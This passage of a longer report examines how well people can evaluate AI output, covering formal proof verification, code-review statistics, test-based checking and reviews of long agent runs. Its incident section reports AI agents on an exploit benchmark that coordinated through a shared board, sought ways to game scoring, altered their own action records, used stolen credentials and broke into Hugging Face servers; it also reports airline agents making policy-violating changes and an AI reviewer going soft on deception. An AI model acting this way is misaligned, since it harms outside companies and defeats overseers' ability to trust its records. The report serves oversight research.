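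Benjamin Friedman takes a middle position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as trusting an authority and doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton are right that a certificate can't replace what people learn from reading. The August results included the construction of a group that is not sofic, meaning roughly that finite permutations can't approximate it. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio read the paper as he would have read a human's, and his reading led to some history and a new theorem that the Lean proof didn't provide. According to Scientific American, he and his colleagues found that the paper's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Sienicki and Sienicki report that he then used the same criterion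 to build a different kind of example.

An evaluator deciding whether to accept a theorem needs to know only whether it is true. A checked proof settles that once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The loss of understanding when few people read a proof matters a great deal for mathematics as a human activity, but it doesn't raise the false acceptance rate.

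### Errors that human readers missed

DeMillo and Lipton describe mathematicians' scrutiny as a filter, and recent searches suggest how many errors get past it. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich summarizes one such search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, they classified the counterexamples by severity.

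| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal wording fails, though the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the earlier group, nearly two thirds of the papers had a main theorem that was false as written, though the author could usually fix it easily. The search could not detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, so the share of papers with some error is probably higher.

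Gehrunger thinks the later improvement probably came about because authors had begun to run AI checks before posting. Alternatively, more of the recent papers may contain AI-written arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to find. The fall in major errors is also uncertain because the later figure represents only two papers.

Peer review misses errors too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he checked these himself and confirmed them all. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, in a section containing a calculation he had wondered about for some time. Aided evaluation worked well here because an expert could confirm each error once the AI had pointed to it, but the result doesn't show how many errors the AI missed.

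### What is left for people to judge

People can safely accept outputs they could never evaluate by reading if a mechanical check exists, as in mathematics. A threshold commitment that counted every unreadable proof as a failure of human evaluation would therefore apply first where that failure does the least harm.

Human auditors need to understand only the statement instead of following the proof, which cut the text to be read for the August results by a factor of 379. They still have to judge the statement by inspection. An auditor may lack the specialist knowledge, have too many statements to read, or miss a misplaced "for every". None of the 2026 audits measured how often experts accept misstated theorems, although researchers could find out by planting errors like the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem.

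The approach works in other fields only to the extent that people can define exactly what a correct output is. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures what the program's users need, and software tests have a similar limit. For a treatment plan or a research proposal, nobody knows how to write a specification that a kernel could check.

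## Code review in companies and open-source projects

Before a change enters a shared codebase, its author usually opens a pull request, and at least one colleague reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves the change or asks for revisions. GitHub and similar services log every comment and approval, so code review has produced the largest body of records on how people evaluate AI output at work. The logs don't record which changes were actually flawed, so researchers can see what reviewers did but have to infer whether those reviewers could tell a flawed change from a sound one.

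If review of AI-written code is failing, reviewers may be unable to judge the code, or they may have stopped trying. More reviewing time would help mainly in the second case.

### What a reviewer has time to check

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of code review: finding defects, improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. A review that catches no bugs may still serve the other purposes, but only finding defects and improving the code involve judging the output.

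Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, contractors looking for inserted bugs took about 50 minutes per program. At that pace, the median respondent could review 7 to 12 pull requests a week.

In 50 minutes, a reviewer can follow the changed lines, look at the tests and ask about odd choices. Foreseeing how the change will affect the rest of the system is much harder. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but broke mail viewing in nearly every case. The team noticed only after merging it. Other interviewees described similar changes that build correctly, pass their tests and look wrong only to someone who knows the surrounding code.

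### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed company record. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

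The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Measure | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests the company labeled as AI-authored | near 0% | about 90% |
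| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Each reviewer received twice as many pull requests and still approved about half of them without comment, so the number of silent approvals roughly doubled for the median reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

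The share of pull requests that people at the company commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but volume tripled, so they commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. This suggests that reviewers had not given up. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew much faster, about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%.

Some of that growth was company policy, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It kept up by sending fewer changes to careful reviewers, who did not get any faster. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

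Reviewers also don't seem to have been more careless with AI-authored changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The AI-labeled changes may have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that reviewers check code less carefully because AI wrote it.

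Approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code closely or not at all. Half the company's pull requests were already approved without comments before AI wrote much of its code.

### Two readings of a flat failure rate

If worse code had been getting through review, developers should have had to undo or repair more of it. The study found no sign of this. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change if it was AI-authored, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were mostly just more active. The difference between the two increases is well within what chance would produce, and the result after two weeks was similar.

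One reading is that the code was sound. Models may have made fewer mistakes, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The other reading is that defects went in and nobody noticed them. A simple product shows why the record fits both. As before, *b* is the share of submitted changes that are flawed and *f* the false acceptance rate. Let *d* be the share of accepted flaws that somebody discovers and repairs within the period studied. The share of changes that show up as failures is then

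*b* × *f* × *d*.

Suppose 10% of changes used to be flawed, review let half of those through, and developers soon found 60% of the flaws that got in. Visible failures would be 3% of changes. Now suppose review stopped catching anything. Visible failures would still be 3% if models halved the share of flawed changes, because 5% of changes would bring in flaws and developers would find 60% of them. They would also be 3% if the code got no better and developers found only 30% of the flaws that got in, but twice as many flaws would then enter the codebase as before.

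There are reasons to worry about *d*. Developers who have never read a piece of code are less likely to notice that it misbehaves, and some defects take longer than two weeks to do damage. With AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. AI tools also tend to write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to identify. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they could not rule out slower damage because they had no data on outages or on which lines each fix repaired.

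Other data could distinguish between the readings. Experts could examine a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 at length, without knowing who or what wrote them. That would estimate how many flaws got in, including those nobody has noticed yet. The company could trace each outage to the change that caused it, over a year instead of two weeks. It could also randomly assign low-risk changes to human review or automatic approval and compare their later defects to measure what the human reviewers add. A planted-error test would measure *f* directly.

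### Approving more and commenting less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's history to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's history to 0.79 in the last tenth.

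Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many uneventful approvals. They make a good case that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose.

Their argument against the other explanation, that the agents' code got better, is weaker. They reason that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they take the drop in comments as a sign of less effort. But reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would lead to fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. It would also produce the pattern they emphasize, that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most were also those whose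 comments fell most.

Yu and colleagues also report that approval varied with a reviewer's experience, not with the calendar date. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same experience effect, but it uses the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that the median human comment on a line of code was 11 words long, which suggests how little a comment reveals.

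Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of agents' code is becoming more common. Over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both results can be right, because Agarwal's team measured how many changes get reviewed and Yu's team measured what happens during reviews.

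Agarwal and colleagues warn that their result depends on how they classify a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it. In their data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, and 21.5% of human pull requests had no review more independent than that. The rate of independent review for agents' code is higher than the human rate if those developers count as independent reviewers, and lower if they count as authors approving their own work.

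The choice of comparison matters just as much. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests got no review of any kind. But in projects that also had pull requests by people, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 34.5% of the human ones. Many of those reviews came from AI tools, and by Duma and colleagues' counts a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in the agents' group and 31% in the human group.

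In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on human changes. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people were evaluating the agents' code.

### Review rates at AI organizations

Most of this evidence comes from 2025 and covers projects of all kinds. Bodkin and colleagues looked at the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI, up to June 2026, with the first quarter of 2024 as a baseline. They counted a pull request as AI-written if it carried a visible trace, such as an automatic note that Claude had helped. By the end of the period, about 17% of pull requests carried one. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

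People other than the author reviewed roughly 80% of merged changes with no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024. For changes with a trace, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower when every pull request counted equally, but a few projects that merge huge numbers of pull requests dominate that average. Bodkin and colleagues also weighted each project by its number of active core contributors, and the gap disappeared. In April 2026, for example, the unweighted rates were 70.4% for AI changes and 78.5% for the rest, while the weighted rates were 78.0% and 77.5%. So a typical contributor works on a project that reviews both kinds of change about equally often, and the shortfall comes from high-volume projects.

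Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024 and fewer than 30% in some months of 2026. The definition depends only on volume, so some accounts may not use AI at all.

Reviews can also become less thorough while the review rate stays stable. Among changes that people did review, comments per thousand lines fell by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI changes and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Multiplying the two suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on almost three times as much code. This calculation is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but the software company's reviewers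 also gave about the same amount of attention as the amount of code grew.

The decline for changes without an AI trace has more than one possible cause. Some of those changes were probably AI-written too, and reviewers with large amounts of AI code to review have less time for each change.

### AI help with reviewing

Newman and colleagues tested whether developers who used AI reviewers found it easier to keep up with the volume of code to review. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. Among respondents, 82% had used AI to review code. Of those asked, 78% said AI had made their reviews better and 68% said faster.

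Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, as several interviewees said they had. The survey therefore doesn't rule out that AI review saves time, because users might have been even further behind without it. But reviewers who said keeping up was difficult outnumbered those who disagreed by more than three to one, even though nearly everyone at the company had access to these tools.

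The answers also show that some reviewers know they are skimming and would prefer not to. Of the respondents, 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time, and 47% said this had become more common, while 19% said it had become less common. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others had deliberately changed what they look for. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward design and intent, leaving the details to AI tools or to nobody.

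Some answers also suggested that reviewers can't always evaluate the code. Of the respondents, 40% said that subtly incorrect code had become more common, while 26% said it had become rarer. Similarly, 49% said that authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before, while 26% said less often. Reviewers used to be able to ask the author why a line was there, but if the author answers that the AI did it, they have to work out its purpose from the code. AI review has a similar problem. At least half the time, 54% said, its comments missed important issues, and 46% said they worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient because they had relied on it.

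All of this is self-reported, and only 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers. The interviews and survey also conflicted in places. For example, interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments more often than before, while survey respondents reported the reverse. Newman and colleagues suggest that these problems most affect the people who review the most code, whom they had sought out for interviews.

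### What laboratory staff say

People who work at the leading AI companies have said openly that they no longer read much of the code. Daniel Selsam, an early developer of the proof checker Lean who now works at OpenAI, published *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) mainly to warn that models can increasingly detect when people are testing them. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam also says that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work driven by models, and writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

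An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as "roon" wrote in 2026 that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. In Anthropic's 2026 report *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an unnamed employee describes days when everything breaks and adds, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

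These remarks come from three people, who may or may not be typical of their colleagues. Selsam was arguing for caution and so had reason to choose striking examples. But the companies describe their own work similarly. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic at its third step, where AI reviews the code automatically and people intervene only for exceptions. Anthropic also reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which it defines as completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Google says that engineers approve its AI-generated code, but none of the three companies has published how often its reviewers catch a flaw.

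### Tests in place of reading

Programmers have always judged code by its results as well as by reading it. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares what it does with what it should do. If the tests are good enough, perhaps nobody needs to read the code. The company StrongDM forbids human review of code in its instructions to its agents, which Newman and colleagues quote. The Debian project and the security organization OWASP, by contrast, require human review of every pull request.

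*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked at the same time on a compiler for the language C. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In about two weeks in early 2026, the copies produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need more than eight working weeks to read it all once.

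Carlini put the effort into tests instead, because the agents would work toward passing whatever tests they were given. Programmers had spent decades building test suites for C compilers, and Claude's compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of these suites. It could also build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is a far harder test than any short program.

The kernel caused trouble at first because compiling it is one enormous task. If the finished kernel failed to run, the agents couldn't tell which of its thousands of files their compiler had mistranslated, so they all ended up working on the same bug. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that people already trust. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, Claude's compiler had probably translated its files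 correctly. If it failed, the script switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the fault down to a few files. Different agents could then work on different bugs, and nobody had to read the compiler's code to find them.

The tests checked whether compiled programs gave the right answers, but revealed little about their speed. Even with its optimizations on, Claude's compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all of its optimizations off. Soon after the release, users also reported that, on their machines, the compiler that could build Linux could not compile "hello world", the five-line program beginners write first. It looked for standard files in the wrong place, and the tests missed this because they had never run on a computer set up like those users' machines.

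The tests also had to keep changing. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks on every change. Carlini, who used to be paid to break into companies' software to find its weaknesses, was uneasy about programmers releasing code they had never verified themselves. Tests help least with security, because they check the program only on inputs somebody chose, and an attacker looks for one that nobody thought of.

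Few projects are as easy to check as a C compiler, because the C language has a written standard, public test suites and another trusted compiler to compare against. The software company's developers were writing new features for customer-support software, which had no earlier version to check against. Someone has to decide what such a feature should do and write tests for that behavior. When the same AI system writes both the feature and its tests, it can make the same misunderstanding of the request in both, and the tests will pass.

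## Long agent runs and what reviewers could reconstruct

Code reviewers mostly look at a finished change. An agent that has worked for hours or days also leaves a trajectory, which records the reasoning text, actions and results of each step. Anyone who wants to know whether the agent did something forbidden along the way has to check the trajectory.

A step in an agent's trajectory may matter only much later, whereas a single answer can be judged on its own. An agent that misreads a date format in its first hour can build a day's work on the mistake, and every later step will look correct given the ones before it. A good result can also hide a forbidden step. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of airline customer-service agents in which 8 to 17% of the agents' database changes violated the airline's policy even when the database ended up in the correct state.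 For example, an agent might cancel a booking for the right person without checking who was asking. When many agents work at once, the reason for one agent's action may be in another agent's trajectory.

### How long the reading would take

METR, an organization that tests AI systems independently of their developers, examined about 1,300 agent trajectories for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most were very long, "often many millions of tokens", and some were far too long for anyone to read in full.

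A run of 3 million tokens is about 2.25 million words, at three words for every four tokens. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read it, or nearly four working weeks. A thousand such runs would take 150,000 hours, about 75 years of full-time work. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because much of the text is code and program output, which a reader can sometimes skip and sometimes has to read slowly. But even if they are ten times too high, reading a thousand runs would take one person more than seven years.

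AI models read much faster than people. OpenAI eventually let METR's investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, models could read all thousand runs in about eight minutes.

### What OpenAI noticed at the time

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program by using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the test programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system. Hundreds of them later broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

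The first warning came on July 4, before the main experiments began, when heavy traffic from agents brought down the shared system. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations and dealt with a vulnerability that had given agents administrator access. On July 6 it replaced the system with a fresh copy, which also erased the messages that agents had left there. It approved a restart on July 7, and within a day new agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face began early on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13.

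People learned the scale of the effort only by going through the records afterwards. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Judging by the records, the agents seemed to be looking for clues about how ExploitGym's scoring worked more than for answers to steal. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the string that counts as a correct answer, but they believed a model would read their trajectories and disqualify any that had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check. Agents could have scored full marks by submitting those strings, and someone judging only by the result would have counted their runs as successes.

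The early steps would have been easy to overlook. On July 9 one agent asked whether any other had login details for Hugging Face. A second agent found some about a day later, and the break-in began the day after that. Other agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to test an idea for the group. Someone who read only one of those trajectories would see an agent do this on request, but would need other trajectories to learn who wanted it and why. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, 9 agents had at some point taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

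### How three people read 1,300 trajectories

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Working twelve hours a day, the three would have had 216 hours in total, enough to read about one and a half trajectories by the estimate above.

The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from the company. Sol agents, many of them directing further agents, searched the trajectories for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to inspect. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR says the investigators tried to check this work but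 in practice had to defer to it substantially.

Spot checks were difficult because the passages made little sense out of context. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

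The reconstruction also depended on which records OpenAI supplied. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 trajectories found by searching for signs of the break-in, which tends to miss agents that contributed in less obvious ways. For the third, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether the combined set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though many trajectories had small gaps. This is one of the stronger checks in the investigation because it compares two different records, the board and the trajectories, although OpenAI supplied both.

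The investigators caught several mistakes by their AI readers, some only after a while. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another invented differences between two sets of trajectories. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

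Sol was also an interested party, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Nearly all the others ran an unreleased research model. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. If so, people had the skill to evaluate these trajectories but far too little time. This differs from the grandmasters' failure to see why AlphaZero's moves were good. More reviewers would help with the lack of time, but not by much at four weeks per trajectory.

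### What they could not settle

In about 7% of the trajectories, the agent altered its own record at some point to show a different action from the one it took. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. But Sol's search for them missed several that were found in other ways, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. More skillful alterations would be harder to find. Reviewers of these runs therefore can't assume that the record is accurate, as an evaluator can with the moves in a chess game or the code in a code review.

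Other figures depend heavily on definitions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their records, while earlier, looser searches found about 50%. The investigators never found out why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They could not question the research model or rerun it under different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated it.

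OpenAI and METR had also agreed to leave out some questions, including how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed that outside investigators examine such questions after serious incidents, and had said this could take weeks or months.

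OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that some of its decisions about wording and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The objection is fair, but OpenAI did hand over more than a thousand unredacted trajectories, and outsiders could have learned very little without them.

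### How often an AI reader is wrong

METR's investigators couldn't measure Sol's error rate because they had no answer key. Im measured it on much shorter runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records, and a written policy limits which changes it may make. Im collected 2,160 of these conversations. Im and a colleague then labeled 120 without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set.

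The main AI judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which read each transcript and passed or failed it. People had failed the agent in about 43% of the conversations for not handling the request correctly. The judge passed about 92% of these, which is its false acceptance rate, and they made up 39.9% of all conversations. It also passed about 97% of the conversations that people had passed, and the ones it wrongly failed made up 1.8% of all conversations. Of the conversations the judge passed, people had failed 42%, only slightly below the 43% for all conversations.

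GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR relied on, did much better. It wrongly passed 13.1% of all conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. That means it passed 30% of the flawed conversations and 77% of the sound ones, so 23% of those it passed were flawed.

Im looked separately at 11 conversations in which the agent had changed a record when it should have refused. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent canceled it, the conversation ended politely, and the small judge passed it. Im also tried giving the judges the policy:

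| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Given the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the agents that had done nothing wrong. The simple rule, which uses no AI, checks whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. It scores perfectly in the middle column because Im counts a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. The rule doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one, and it missed 25 conversations in which the agent made such a change wrongly or at the wrong time. Still, it rarely failed good work, and a company could apply it to any type of request for which the company can say in advance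 whether a change should follow.

The two human annotators also found it hard to judge whether agents had complied with the policy, and agreed 65% of the time. They then met and decided to count a conversation as compliant if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but partly because both now said "compliant" more often. Corrected for chance, it was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rule that called every conversation compliant would have matched the final labels 69% of the time, and none of the four main evaluators, including the answer key, did better. The annotators also improved their agreement modestly by judging only how each conversation ended, which ignores the intermediate steps that are the reason to read a trajectory.

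About half the transcripts in the labeled sample were under 12,000 characters, short enough to read in ten minutes. METR's trajectories were roughly a thousand times longer. Im's percentages don't apply directly to METR's review, because METR's investigators also asked broader questions and could run many Sol agents on the same material. But if Sol accepts three in ten flawed runs when the whole record fits on a few pages, there is good reason to be cautious about its reading of a run several million tokens long.

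### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

Im could measure errors because each task was short and came with an answer key. Such tests become very expensive to build for longer tasks. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

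One reason is that someone has to measure how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR had to estimate the rest. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

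Without those timings, the results depend on how the data are analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon reported as 10 hours could really be about 4 hours or 23.

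Tasks without a checkable answer also need human judges. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs, none of which they considered useful. The researchers could evaluate this work, so a capability that is hard to measure isn't necessarily beyond human evaluation. But measuring a model on long tasks and reviewing its long runs both take skilled people many hours, and tasks are getting longer much faster than the supply of those people is growing.

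Reviewers face obstacles besides length. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests at the UK AI Security Institute, that several of the properties that make it possible to follow what agents do are weakening.

### What a review can show when it starts from a failure

An incident review can establish that something happened and roughly how. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that existing checks would stop such behavior before it did harm. In the OpenAI case, the company approved new runs on July 7, just after an outage and a security investigation, and within four days agents were attacking another company.

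A review can't show how often such failures happen, because people investigate only the ones they notice. The July 4 outage happened because the agents generated too much traffic, and the attack reached another company's systems. Agents that cheated quietly within their own test environments might have caused neither, and so gone unnoticed. If the number of known incidents doubles, agents may be behaving worse or people may be looking harder.

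Successful reconstruction also makes review look more capable than it would be before anyone knows what to look for. OpenAI found the relevant 1,196 trajectories by searching for a phrase that marked the agents' message board. A reviewer on July 9 would not have known the phrase, or that the message board existed. After an incident of its own, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and added real-time monitoring of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Such monitoring may catch a problem sooner, but the human or automated monitor has to work without hindsight.

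A developer could learn more about how often problems occur by giving the same scrutiny to runs in which nobody noticed anything wrong. METR's investigation used about $300 of computing per trajectory, so at the same rate a random sample of 100 such runs would cost around $30,000, and people would also need time to check the findings. The AI readers would still miss some problems. To estimate how many, the developer would have to plant known violations in some of the records.

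## Whether a commitment made now would come too late

If a developer wanted to make a threshold commitment in late 2026, some critics would say it was too late because AI had already passed the threshold, so the promise would be empty. Others would say it was too late because any threshold the developer named would apply to models its customers already use, so the developer would find a way around it.

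### Whether anything is left to bind

The first argument runs as follows:

1. A threshold commitment binds a developer only if the threshold still lies ahead.
2. AI has already passed the level at which human evaluation stops working.
3. So a commitment made now binds the developer to nothing.

The first premise is false because a threshold commitment is a conditional promise, which applies at once if its condition already holds. For example, a driver who promised to stop driving when their eyesight fell below the legal standard must stop today if they learn that this happened last year.

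A developer that makes its promise late has less time to prepare. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such promises for AI, calls them if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under these commitments, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model until they are. Karnofsky thinks these promises help companies plan. A company that expects to reach that capability in two years knows what it has to build by then. Anthropic, for example, said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next set of safeguards before a model needed them. A developer that has already passed its threshold has no time to prepare in advance, so its promise is harder to keep.

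The second premise is true of some outputs and evaluators but not others, and it doesn't specify which it means. Grandmasters can't judge many of a chess program's moves by inspection, and readers with three minutes per answer did worse than guessing once a model had been trained to win their approval. But people who questioned GPT-3.5 could still tell its wrong answers from its right ones to some extent, and METR's researchers could tell that the AI evaluations that models designed weren't useful.

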